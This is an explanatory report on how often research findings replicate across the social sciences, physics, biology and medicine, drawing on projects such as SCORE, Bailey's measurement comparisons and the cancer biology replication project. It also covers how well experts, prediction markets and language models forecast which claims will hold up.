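None of these measures is right for every purpose. A teacher who wants to know whether a reading programme helps at all needs a different test from a school district deciding whether the gain is worth the cost. An assistant that says about half of social science findings replicate should be able to explain that "replicate" here means finding a significant effect in the same direction. When the replication teams judged for themselves whether a finding had held up, they nearly always agreed with that measure.

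The 49% figure also has a limited scope. SCORE covered positive, quantitative claims in prominent journals up to 2018, and it could not test papers too expensive to repeat. The main results exclude 27 replications that mixed new data with the original data. They also exclude 19 claims from 14 papers, mostly because the replications had too few participants. The figure may be too low for a new study with a public analysis plan and a large sample.

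### Reproducibility and robustness give other rankings

SCORE also checked whether the original numbers were right. The researchers could obtain data from the original authors for 24% of 600 papers. The published summary by Miske and colleagues reports that, of 143 papers with usable data, 53.6% were precisely reproducible and 73.5% were at least approximately reproducible. Disciplines do differ in reproducibility. The first three rows below come from their accepted manuscript, and the last row gives the replication results for comparison.

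| Share of papers | Economics | Political science | Other four disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data available from the authors | 39% | 54% | 15% |
| Precisely reproducible | 67% | 65% | 38% |
| At least approximately reproducible | 73% | 83% | 65% |
| Replicated with other data | 43% | 52% | 50% |

Economics does well on reproducibility but poorly on replication, while education is the reverse. Only about 3% of education papers had data available, and *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* puts education's reproducibility at 25%, the lowest of the six disciplines, though education had the highest replication rate.

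Commentators have reached different verdicts. Econlib, an economics website, noted that economics had the highest rate of exact reproduction, though it called this a low bar. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Most Published Research Findings Are Directionally Correct*, a participant in the project wrote that economics and political science "look the best". Someone who read only the replication results would put economics last. An assistant that learns its opinion of a discipline from such commentary could pick up either verdict without knowing which measure it was based on.

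Much of the difference in reproducibility may come from journals' rules. In 2018, about 78% of the economics and political science journals in the sample required authors to share data or code or checked the results themselves, compared with 7% of the journals in other fields. Where journals required data sharing, about 70% of the tested papers were precisely reproducible, compared with 40% where journals had no such rules. This evidence is only suggestive, because journals that adopt strict rules may differ in other ways. But if the rules are the cause, an assistant would learn more from a journal's policy than from a paper's discipline. Checking policies would also help it notice improvements like the one outside economics and political science, where 43% of the journals had at least one of these policies by mid-2025.

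The robustness results are similar. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) covers 100 studies. At least five analysts reanalysed the data from each study, testing the original claim in whatever way they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite. The estimated effect sizes varied more. Only 34% were within 0.05 of the original on a standard scale called Cohen's d, and 57% were within 0.20.

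Economics, political science and psychology were the only disciplines with enough studies to compare, and Aczel and colleagues saw no large differences between them. Agreement varied more by type of study, with all the analysts supporting the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments but fewer than a third of the observational studies. Observational studies usually involve more choices, such as which other variables to adjust for. These comparisons were exploratory. The project had also dropped papers whose original results could not be reproduced, so typical papers may be less robust than these.

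A separate project, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026), did find a significant difference between the two disciplines. It checked 110 papers from 2022 and 2023, all from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. About 85% were computationally reproducible. When researchers changed the analysis, 78% of significant results in political science stayed significant in the same direction, compared with 71% in economics (P = 0.012).

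That P-value probably overstates the evidence. The test treated 2,695 reanalyses as separate observations, but they came from only 110 papers, and reanalyses of the same paper tend to succeed or fail together. The economics papers also faced more of the harder checks. For example, 38% of economics reanalyses changed which observations to include, one of the toughest checks, compared with 20% in political science. Even if the seven-point gap is real, it is a difference in robustness. SCORE's correlations between replicability, reproducibility and robustness ranged from −0.23 to 0.30, so a discipline's rank on one is a weak guide to its rank on another. According to the Center for Open Science, no field did consistently better on all three.

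### What researchers expected

In August 2019, before the replications were complete, Gordon and colleagues asked people to forecast SCORE's replication rate for each discipline. The 226 who answered were mostly academics. About a third had been involved in a replication study, and nearly half had registered a study plan in advance.

| Discipline | Average forecast | SCORE result |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 58% | 42.5% |
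| Political science | 49% | 52.0% |
| Sociology | 45% | 51.1% |
| Business | 43% | 47.2% |
| Psychology | 42% | 49.0% |
| Education | 42% | 63.1% |
| All disciplines | 49% | 49.3% |

The respondents predicted the overall replication rate almost exactly, but they ranked economics first and education joint last, the opposite of what happened. Participants in a prediction market, who traded contracts that paid out according to the results, also ranked economics first and education last.

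Gordon and colleagues suspected that people had based their forecasts on earlier replication projects where these existed. If so, the high forecast for economics may have been based largely on 18 laboratory experiments. Loyalty to the field may also have raised it, because respondents interested in economics forecast a higher rate for it than the others did, and there was no clear sign of this in any other discipline. The respondents also expected newer papers to replicate more often, with forecast rates rising from 43% for 2009–2010 to 55% for 2017–2018, but SCORE found no significant difference by year.

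The forecasts for economics and education both fall within the confidence intervals for those disciplines, so they are not clearly wrong, and a larger sample might still put economics ahead. But an assistant that had copied this ranking in 2019 would have relied on a shared impression that the best data since then do not support.

### How much the field's name helps a forecast

The Brier score can show what such a ranking is worth. The scores below are a new calculation from the published rates, and neither SCORE's researchers nor Gordon and colleagues reported them. If a discipline's true replication rate is p and a forecaster gives all its papers a probability of q, the average score for that discipline is:

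Brier score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

For economics, p is 0.425 and the survey forecast q is 0.58. The first term is 0.244 and the second is 0.024, for a total of 0.268. Averaging over all 164 papers gives these results:

| Forecast for each paper | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 49%, whatever the discipline | 0.250 |
| The discipline's actual rate in SCORE | 0.248 |
| The discipline's average forecast in the 2019 survey | 0.257 |

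The middle row is the best possible score for anyone who knows only a paper's discipline, and achieving it requires knowing the results in advance. It is only about 0.002 better than the score from predicting 49% for every paper. If all six disciplines had the same true replication rate and each paper either replicated or didn't, fitting a separate rate to each discipline after the fact would improve the score by more than that through luck alone, about 0.008 on average. So there is no sign in these data that knowing the discipline helps predict whether a paper will replicate.

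The survey's ranking did worse than no ranking, and slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. Economics and education together accounted for nearly three-quarters of its extra error but only 37 papers. The market's forecasts would have scored about 0.260.

SCORE might have missed real differences between disciplines, but knowing about moderate ones would not help a forecaster much. If the disciplines' true replication rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, knowing each rate instead of only the average would improve an assistant's Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01. The rest of the error comes from differences between papers in the same discipline, and an assistant can reduce it only if it can tell sound claims from unsound ones.

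Subfields may be more useful than disciplines for predicting replication. By the 2015 psychology project's own count, 21 of 42 cognitive studies replicated (50%) but only 14 of 55 social ones (25%). Predicting the combined rate for all 97 studies gives a Brier score of 0.231, while predicting each subfield's own rate gives 0.216. This also relies on hindsight, but the improvement is about six times as large as the one from using separate rates for SCORE's six disciplines, and larger than chance would usually produce. An assistant that knows only that a claim comes from psychology would do better to find out which subfield it comes from than to compare psychology with economics.

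## How physics, biology and medicine compare

No project has replicated a random sample of physics papers as SCORE did for the social sciences, so physics has no replication rate to compare with SCORE's 49%. Most people would expect the rate in physics to be far higher. The evidence for physics is indirect, and much of it comes from repeated measurements of quantities such as the lifetime of a particle or the speed of light. When two laboratories' results differ by much more than their stated errors allow, at least one has probably made a mistake or underestimated its uncertainty. Biologists have run replication projects, but on experiments they picked for their fame or their method. In medicine, later trials have tested many earlier claims, though rarely a random selection of them.

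### How well physicists' measurements agree

In 1987 Hedges, in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?*, compared 13 reviews of measurements in particle physics with 13 reviews of studies in psychology and education. Physicists already had a way to check whether a set of results is consistent, called the Birge ratio:

Birge ratio = Σ (distance from the average / stated error)² / (number of results − 1)

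The average gives more weight to more precise results. If the stated errors account for all the differences between results, the ratio should be close to 1. Suppose three laboratories measure a particle's lifetime as 10, 12 and 14 units, each with a stated error of 1. The squared distances from the average of 12 are 4, 0 and 4, so the ratio is 8/2, or 4, and the results are inconsistent. If each laboratory had stated an error of 2, the ratio would be 1 and the results would count as consistent.

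| | Particle physics | Psychology and education |
|---|---|---|
| Average Birge ratio, all studies | 2.11 | 2.09 |
| Reviews with significant disagreement | 6 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Studies left out to improve agreement or quality | 34% | 4% |
| Average Birge ratio afterwards | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Reviews with significant disagreement afterwards | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

Physicists' published averages look more consistent than the raw results partly because their reviewers leave out many studies. They exclude studies for reasons such as poor data, a missing error estimate or disagreement with the other results.

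Larry Hedges warned that neither set of reviews was representative. He chose the psychology and education reviews partly because he had their data. For several of them, he first allowed for expected differences, such as those between age groups, which makes the results look more consistent. For physics, he used the masses and lifetimes of relatively well-understood particles, and he gave examples of other physical measurements that were worse. A 1961 handbook of metals listed the thermal conductivity of 64 elements. By 1975, scientists knew that 25 of the values were off by more than 10%, and one was off by 245%.

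The Birge ratio also does not measure precision. Two studies of a teaching method may agree only because their margins of error are wide enough to include both a large benefit and none. Physicists can disagree about the fourth digit of a number and still know far more about it than educators know about the teaching method.

Physical constants allow a stricter test, because later measurements are often precise enough to show how wrong the earlier ones were. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff found that physicists had often understated their uncertainty. Even Raymond Birge, for whom the Birge ratio is named, did so in 1941, when he recommended a value of 299,776 km per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The true figure is about 16 km per second higher.

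In *Not Normal* (2016), the physicist David Bailey made a much larger comparison, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired up the measurements of each quantity and counted how often the two differed by more than a given multiple of their combined stated error. His medical data come from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of trials. The psychology row uses 87 pairs of original and repeated studies from the 2015 psychology project.

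| Share of pairs that differ by more than | 2 errors | 3 errors | 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if stated errors were right | 4.6% | 0.3% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Psychology | 31% | not given | 2.3% |

In both particle physics and medicine, about one pair of measurements in 13 differs by more than three times the stated error, when the stated errors imply about one in 370. Bailey had to allow 3.7 times the stated error in particle physics and 3.5 times in medicine to cover 95% of the differences, compared with the textbook figure of about 2. An assistant predicting how far the next measurement may fall from the last should therefore nearly double the stated margin in either field. The psychology figures are harder to compare because most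 of the original studies were published with significant results, which tend to exaggerate effects.

Some errors are nearly impossible to anticipate. For the first five years of LEP, a particle collider at CERN, nobody realised that local trains were affecting measurements of a particle's mass. Current from the electric railway was leaking through the ground into the vacuum pipe and changing the accelerator's magnetic field.

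Measurements improve faster in physics than in medicine. The uncertainty of nuclear and particle measurements typically halves every 15 years, and a new nuclear measurement is usually about twice as precise as the best earlier one. A new medical trial is usually less precise than the best earlier one, because halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many patients. Physicists can therefore often wait for a better measurement to settle a doubtful result, while doctors may have to act on the evidence they have.

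The similarity between physics and medicine is also limited in scope, because Bailey included only quantities with at least five measurements and took the medical ones from large reviews. His method therefore leaves out single-study claims, where an assistant most needs a default. He also found that physics results published close together in time agree better than those published further apart. This suggests that physicists' expectations or shared methods influence their results, so some of the agreement in the table may be artificial.

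### The five-sigma rule

Particle physicists announce a discovery only at five sigma, a level that chance alone would reach about once in 3 million tests. A sigma is one standard deviation, a measure of how much a result varies by chance. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, notes that journals are very reluctant to use the word "discovery" for anything weaker.

The five-sigma rule goes back to the 1960s, when physicists searched for new particles by looking for bumps in graphs. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) quotes an estimate by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld that the field was producing "at least 100,000 potential bumps per year". If none of them were real, about 135 would still pass three sigma each year by chance, and about three would pass four sigma. A false bump would pass five sigma only about once in 35 years. Anyone who looks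 in enough places will find something unusual, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. Rosenfeld added that a researcher needed only "a little enthusiasm" to turn a two- or three-sigma fluctuation into a four- or five-sigma one.

More recent experience supports the caution. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a signal that the two largest experiments at CERN both saw at the same energy, one at 3.9 sigma and the other at 3.4. The signal disappeared when they collected more data. Underestimated errors are another reason for the rule. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) points out that if the main source of error is twice as large as physicists think, a four-sigma effect is really a two-sigma one. Bailey's figures suggest that such mistakes are common.

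A single threshold is still crude. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) objects that it ignores how surprising a claim is, and that some physicists now apply it without knowing it was meant for bump hunts. The threshold also gives poor protection against faulty equipment. In 2011 physicists in Italy announced, at six sigma, that particles called neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, and later traced the result mainly to a badly connected cable. An assistant should have been very confident in the Higgs boson at five sigma and very doubtful about the neutrino result at six, because a well-tested theory predicted the first and ruled out the second.

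Other fields could adopt the five-sigma rule, but they would need larger samples. A psychologist looking for a correlation of 0.10, the typical size in SCORE's replications, needs about 780 participants for an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% threshold. For the same chance of passing five sigma, the psychologist would need about 3,400.

Under the rule, particle physicists still see plenty of false bumps in their data, but they announce them as "hints" or "excesses" rather than discoveries. An assistant can use these labels, and shouldn't place as much confidence in a three-sigma hint as in the field's confirmed discoveries.

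### A dispute over Majorana states

Most physicists don't work on particles. Condensed-matter physicists study materials and have no common five-sigma rule for announcing a new state of matter. A higher statistical threshold would not have helped with LK-99, because its odd readings were real and only the explanation was wrong. The search for topological superconductors has run into the same difficulty.

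In theory, certain thin wires have a "Majorana state" at each end, an arrangement of electrons that could protect the information in a quantum computer from disturbance. To detect these states, researchers look for a peak in the wire's conductance at zero voltage. In 2018 a team with many members from Delft in the Netherlands reported in *Nature* that it had found a peak of exactly the predicted height. The paper has since been retracted, according to the reference list of *We cannot believe we overlooked these Majorana discoveries* (2022).

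Frolov and Mourik (2024), who had both worked on the Delft project, dispute another 2018 paper in *Comment on "Ballistic Majorana Nanowire Devices" by Gul et al*. They reanalysed data released in 2021 and 2023, and argue that the devices contained quantum dots, tiny regions that trap electrons and can produce the same peak. They say the original researchers appeared to rule out quantum dots only because they had cropped and arbitrarily adjusted the data. This is one side's account, but anyone can now check the released data.

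*Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (2025) cites an experiment in which ordinary states produced almost the predicted conductance. *"Smoking gun" signatures of topological milestones in trivial materials by measurement fine-tuning* (2023) shows that several supposedly decisive signs of exotic physics can appear in ordinary materials if researchers adjust a device until the pattern emerges and publish only the best data. This is similar to the look-elsewhere effect, except that readers can't tell how many settings the researchers tried. In some cases, a little more data showed that the resemblance to exotic physics was superficial.

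As with LK-99, repeating the experiment would not settle the dispute. An assistant should be much more confident that researchers saw the peak than that a Majorana state caused it. If the assistant relied on the reputation of physics, it would be giving this claim trust that particle physicists earned with very different methods.

### Replications in laboratory biology

Biology has direct replication data for at least some kinds of experiment. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. These were preclinical, meaning that researchers used cells or animals to look for ideas worth testing in patients. Independent reviewers approved each plan before the work began.

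The project finished only 50 of the 193 experiments, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the data needed to calculate the original effect size were public for just four of the 193. Many papers also described their methods too briefly for another laboratory to follow.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Experiments often measured several effects, such as a drug's influence on tumour size and on survival. The table covers the positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers.

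| Criterion | Effects that met it |
|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 79% |
| Original and new data significant when combined | 62% |
| New effect within the range predicted from the original | 58% |
| Same direction and significant | 43% |
| New effect inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 43% |
| Original effect inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 18% |
| New effect at least as large as the original | 3% |

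The 79% is less impressive than it looks, because half the results would be in the original direction by chance alone. The 43% is based on the same test as SCORE's main result. About 87% should have passed that test if the replications had been fully consistent with the original experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the 43% runs from 25% to 62%, so cancer biology could be somewhat better or much worse than the social sciences.

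The median positive effect was 85% smaller in the replication. Small samples probably explain part of this. The median sample size for the original effects was eight, and with so few animals or dishes of cells, only a large apparent effect is likely to be statistically significant. Findings of no effect replicated more often, with 12 of 15 meeting at least three of five criteria, but when the original experiment and its replication are both small, both can easily miss a real effect.

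Famous cancer papers may not be typical of biology. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead chose experiments that used one of three methods common in Brazilian laboratories. One estimates how many cells in a dish are alive, another measures how active a gene is, and the third tests anxiety in rodents by letting them choose between open and enclosed arms of a maze. In 2025, *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* reported that 56 laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments. An independent committee accepted 96 of these replications, covering 47 experiments.

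Between 15% and 45% of the 47 experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the team used. The median original effect was 60% larger than in the replications, and the original results also varied 60% less. The low variation is suspicious because ordinary differences between animals or cell cultures should have appeared in the original experiments too. But the committee rejected a third of the replications, which shows how hard it is to repeat this work properly, so some failures may be the replicators' fault.

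Drug companies have reported even lower success rates. Errington and colleagues cite 25% at Bayer and 11% at Amgen for promising findings in cancer and related fields. Neither company released enough detail for outsiders to check its methods. A research institute for the nerve disease ALS ran tests in mice of more than 100 potential drugs that earlier studies had suggested would work, and found no benefit from any of them. Eight also failed in trials on patients.

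Such failures matter less if laboratory research only has to suggest what to test next. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine for selecting which treatments go on to trials. They think it lets through too many findings that don't hold up, but add that nobody knows how often it discards treatments that would have worked. A stricter machine might discard more of them. An assistant should treat a new result in mice with about as much caution as a new result in psychology, and be more cautious about a claim that a drug that worked in mice will help patients.

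### Medical claims that later studies overturned

Studies of patients are sometimes more reliable than this, depending heavily on their design. In 2005, Ioannidis followed up 49 clinical studies with more than 1,000 citations each. Of these, 45 claimed that a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of the claims, found weaker effects for another seven and confirmed 20. Nobody had properly retested the other 11.

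Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six claims from non-randomised studies, but only nine of the 39 from randomised trials. The best-known example of a contradicted non-randomised claim is hormone therapy after the menopause. Women who took hormones had less heart disease, so many doctors believed the treatment protected the heart, but large trials found no such protection. The women who chose hormones had probably been healthier to begin with. Six studies are too few for a precise rate, but the weaker record of non-randomised studies fits what happened with vitamin D and cancer.

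Practices that doctors use every day can prove useless or harmful. Hospitals once kept the blood sugar of intensive-care patients very low, until a trial with about 6,000 patients found that 27.5% died under this treatment, compared with 24.9% under looser control. Vinay Prasad and colleagues called such cases medical reversals. In 2013 they reported that 363 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2001 and 2010 had tested an established practice. In 146 articles (40%), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or worse, while 138 (38%) supported it. In 2019 Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted 396 reversals among more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals.

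These figures don't mean that 40% of medicine is wrong. Researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt than ones like setting a broken leg, and editors at leading journals favor surprising results. The 396 reversals are about 13% of the trials in the second count, but that isn't the failure rate of accepted practices either, because many of those trials tested new treatments. Still, both counts give an assistant good reason to ask whether a common treatment has ever been tested in a trial. They are also evidence that large trials can correct doctors' beliefs, which is a reason to trust such trials more.

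Large, consistent trials are scarce, however. In 2016, Padhraig Fleming and colleagues reported that 13.5% of 608 Cochrane reviews that used GRADE had high-certainty evidence for the main outcome. In 2022, Jeremy Howick and colleagues applied a tougher test to 1,567 treatments in Cochrane reviews and found high-certainty evidence of a benefit on the main outcome for only 5.6%. Most of the other treatments have not been shown to fail, because a low rating often means only that the trials were small, flawed or few.

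These ratings fit Bailey's finding that medical measurements agree about as well as physical ones. He used treatments with several trials and thousands of patients, while many Cochrane reviews include only a few small trials. An assistant with one default confidence for all of medicine would trust mouse experiments too much and the best trials too little.

### First results on health behaviour

Research on how people's habits affect their health falls between medicine and the social sciences. The Center for Open Science (2025) launched the Replicability Project: Health Behavior to test such studies. According to the Center's *Replicability Project* page, the project covers quantitative studies from 2015 to 2024, and the current round uses existing data, such as health surveys, that the original researchers had not used. Teams had until 1 December 2026 to report, and the Center plans to release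 all the outcomes that month.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives an early replication rate of 46% for the 41 health behaviour claims with completed replications (95% confidence interval roughly 32% to 61%). Earlier rounds of this prediction contest used 262 social science claims from SCORE, of which 52% replicated in one round and 55% in the other. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, so there is no sign yet that health behaviour research is more or less reliable than social science. The results also can't be applied to drug trials, because most of these studies don't assign anyone a treatment.

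### Which comparisons are fair

Brian Nosek, who helped lead both SCORE and the cancer project, told Zimmer (2026) that research is hard "at the frontier of knowledge", whatever the question. The available figures are consistent with this view but can't confirm it, because nobody has tested new claims from all these fields in the same way.

Even identical tests would leave some doubt about how many claims are true. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) shows that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm verdict. When the SCORE results were combined using methods that can correct for bias in the original study, 59% to 81% of the pairs gave significant evidence of an effect, while 55% of claims counted as replicated. The replication rates below may therefore understate how many claims are true.

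| Field | What researchers measured | Result | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | Agreement between repeated measurements | 7.5% of pairs over 3 errors apart | Large medical reviews (7.4%), for the accuracy of stated errors only |
| Condensed-matter physics | Individual disputed claims | No rate | None |
| Cancer biology | Repeats of experiments from high-impact papers | 43% of positive effects | Social science, roughly: same test, different selection |
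| Brazilian biomedicine | Repeats of experiments using three methods | 15% to 45% of experiments | Cancer biology, roughly |
| Famous clinical studies | Later research on 45 claimed benefits | 31% contradicted or weakened | Randomised against non-randomised studies |
| Established treatments | Trials of practices already in use | 40% reversed | None, because researchers choose which practices to test |
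| Health behaviour | Repeats with other data | 46% of 41 claims | SCORE's claims (55%), provisionally |
| Social sciences | Repeats of papers from well-known journals | 49% of papers | The six disciplines with one another, with wide margins |

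## Whether sound claims can be picked out within a field

When about half of a field's new claims replicate, good judgement about individual claims is very useful. If an assistant could tell which claims would replicate, it would hardly need to know the field. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the field's average. The claim-based view therefore depends on this skill, which researchers can measure. People are moderately good at it, and machines have begun to learn it, mainly where they could learn from outcomes in the same kind of research.

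### Experts' forecasts

Zimmer reports that the experts SCORE recruited were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications. Coin tosses would have been right about half the time.

The experts worked in two separate projects, repliCATS and Replication Markets. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim by a set procedure, and the organisers combined their estimates mathematically. In Replication Markets, participants filled in surveys and traded contracts whose prices served as forecasts. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked both against 37 high-powered replications. The markets were typically right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. The best scoring methods raised these figures to 76% for the markets and 78% for the groups, so three-quarters is nearer the best case than the typical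 one. With only 37 replications, the margin of error is about 15 points either way.

Yes-or-no verdicts don't show how well a forecaster ranks claims. Researchers measure ranking with the AUC, the chance that a claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both projects had a median AUC of 0.76.

Forecasters can also rank claims fairly well even when they expect too many to hold. In some earlier replication projects, prediction markets overestimated how many findings would replicate but still gave useful information about which ones would.

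Published statistics contain some of the information needed to predict whether a result will replicate. If a result has a p-value of exactly 0.05 and the true effect is as large as the estimate, a repeat of the same size has only a 50% chance of being significant. For a p-value of 0.005, the chance is 80%. Real chances are lower because published estimates tend to be inflated, but the smaller p-value is still the better sign. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) predicts outcomes from such statistics in economics, psychology and social science, and reports that the predictions match actual replications well. The predictions also use the precision of the replication, which a reader who has only the original paper can't know.

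### SCORE's machine systems

SCORE also paid three teams to automate the task. One team filled a prediction market with software traders, and the others used methods such as scoring a paper's features or mapping the structure of its argument. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) reports that the three systems matched the overall pattern of experts' scores modestly well but could not separate claims that replicated from those that did not.

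The teams had many expert judgements to learn from but few replication outcomes, so they designed their systems to predict what experts would say. A system can match the distribution of experts' scores without learning which claims deserve high scores. SCORE began in 2019, before large language models were widely used, so these results are a limited guide to newer models.

Another option is to combine people and machines. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) studies markets in which people trade alongside trained software agents. It also cites a text-based model that estimated replication probabilities for more than 14,000 psychology articles. Replicators have tested only a small fraction of that number, so nobody can check most of those estimates.

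### Three rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited anyone with an automated method to try to pick out sound claims. Teams received each claim's text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One claim was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. The teams returned a score from 0 to 1 for each claim.

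| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 132, social science | 130, social science | 41, health behaviour |
| Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points apart | 78% and 33% replicated | 61% and 29% replicated |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports on a first round in which teams trained systems on hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects to predict whether claims would replicate. Every team did better than random scores, whose error would average about 0.33, but worse than a forecast of 50% for every claim. About half the claims replicated whether a team had scored them high or low.

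Before the second round, the organisers released the outcomes of the first. In the second round, each team's best set of scores had a Brier score below 0.25. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organisers' paper on the two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The experts' typical accuracy was still higher, though they judged different claims. The Center for Open Science notes that scores for claims that failed still centred on about 0.5, while scores for claims that replicated centred closer to 0.6, so the two groups mostly overlapped. It would call automated prediction a workable way to evaluate research only if Brier scores were consistently below 0.20.

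The improvement probably came from the new training data. In round 1 the teams had to apply lessons from other projects to SCORE's claims, but in round 2 they could learn from SCORE itself. Other changes may also have helped, since seven of the 15 teams were new and returning teams could revise their methods. The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' performance in every round, because each team could submit several sets of scores and the organisers picked the best one after seeing the outcomes.

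In the third round, teams forecast whether claims from a different kind of research would replicate. Their rankings were still fairly accurate, but the claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than the scores implied. The Center for Open Science suggests the teams may have anchored their forecasts to the higher replication rates of the first two rounds.

Anchoring can explain only part of the decline. If a team's forecasts were well calibrated except that all of them were 9 points too high, its Brier score would rise by 0.09², or about 0.008. That could push a score of 0.245 above the 0.25 line, but it can't explain why several teams did much worse. The sample was also small. A fifth of 41 claims is about eight, and every team rated the same claims.

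An assistant that carries a default from one field to another risks the same mistake, and the penalty grows with the square of the error. The error is small between social science and health behaviour. But if the assistant applied the 55% rate from round 2 to the promising cancer findings that Amgen tested, of which 11% held up, the mismatch would add 0.44², or about 0.19, to its Brier score. The total would be 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

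### Good rankings with the wrong probabilities

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test in biology, a benchmark called EDB-Bio built from 96,000 hypotheses that researchers had already tested. The hypotheses fall into three domains: whether a drug changes the activity of a particular gene in cancer cells, whether cancer cells depend on a gene to survive, and whether a genetic variant affects a human trait. Half the hypotheses in each domain are true. For each hypothesis, a model reads up to 16 results from related experiments, then gives the probability that the direct test supported it.

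GPT-5.6-Sol had an AUC of 0.737 and Claude Opus 5 had an AUC of 0.752, both well above chance. But neither model's Brier score was significantly better than that of a constant 50% forecast, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

Suppose 70% of the claims in one group are true and 30% in another, and a model gives them probabilities of 50% and 10%. It has ranked the groups correctly, but both probabilities are 20 points too low. Its Brier score is 0.25, the same as it would get by giving every claim 50%. If it raised every probability by 20 points, its score would improve to 0.21.

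The models' low probabilities might have been sensible outside the benchmark. The original data did not have equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, but Igoe and colleagues balanced them for EDB-Bio. A model that had learned that most drugs don't affect most genes would start with probabilities that were too low for EDB-Bio but about right for a laboratory. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

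Training worked better. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3, an open model, on tens of thousands of hypotheses with known answers, using rules that reward accurate probabilities. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.820. Rescaling an untrained model's probabilities to fit known outcomes came close to the trained models on calibration, but it couldn't improve the ranking of hypotheses.

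A model trained on two of the three domains and tested on the third kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance when the third was drug experiments, but only 26% when it was genetic variants. Its calibration carried over to the new domain, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not.

In round 3 of the replication contest, by contrast, the rankings mostly held up in the new field but calibration got worse. Base rates probably explain much of the difference. Half the hypotheses are true in every EDB-Bio domain, so the right default confidence never changed, and Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why calibration transferred. In the contest, the replication rate fell. Rankings may have transferred better in the contest because health behaviour studies report much the same kinds of statistics as social science studies, whereas knowing which drugs affect which genes is little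 help in judging a genetic variant's effect on height.

EDB-Bio also found that all the models tended to overreact to new results when revising their estimates. The worst, an untrained Qwen3 that answered without reasoning first, made changes about eight times as large, in log odds, as the outcomes justified. The order of the results also affected some models' answers. An assistant with a well-chosen default could therefore still become far too confident after reading one study.

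### Predicting results before they are published

Language models do better with a detailed description of a planned experiment. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models economists' registered study plans and asked how large the effects would be. The models had no internet access, and the results came out after the models' reported training cut-offs. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers.

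Astra's average squared error was 0.021 squared standard deviations. Predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035, and always predicting zero gave 0.040. The average effect is a kind of field-based default, since it reflects what economics experiments usually find. Reading the plan reduced the error by about 39% from that default.

For five of the six models, the ranges that should have contained 80% of results contained between 75% and 83%. Errors were larger on questions with wider ranges, so the width of a range indicated how hard a result would be to predict. An assistant needs such a signal to hedge on some claims within a field and not on others.

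These forecasts concern the size of the effect an experiment will report, not whether the finding will replicate. Nearly all the studies were randomised experiments, and their detailed plans may have made them unusually easy to forecast. An assistant could still compare a new paper's result with a model's prediction from the study's plan. An effect far larger than predicted may be real, but it is a good reason to look for errors.

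Some researchers instead ask a model to play the participants. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated people making foreign-policy decisions, mainly with GPT-4o, an older model. In group settings, the simulated and human effects were in the same direction in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would match at least five about 11% of the time, and the simulated effects sometimes differed in size from the human ones.

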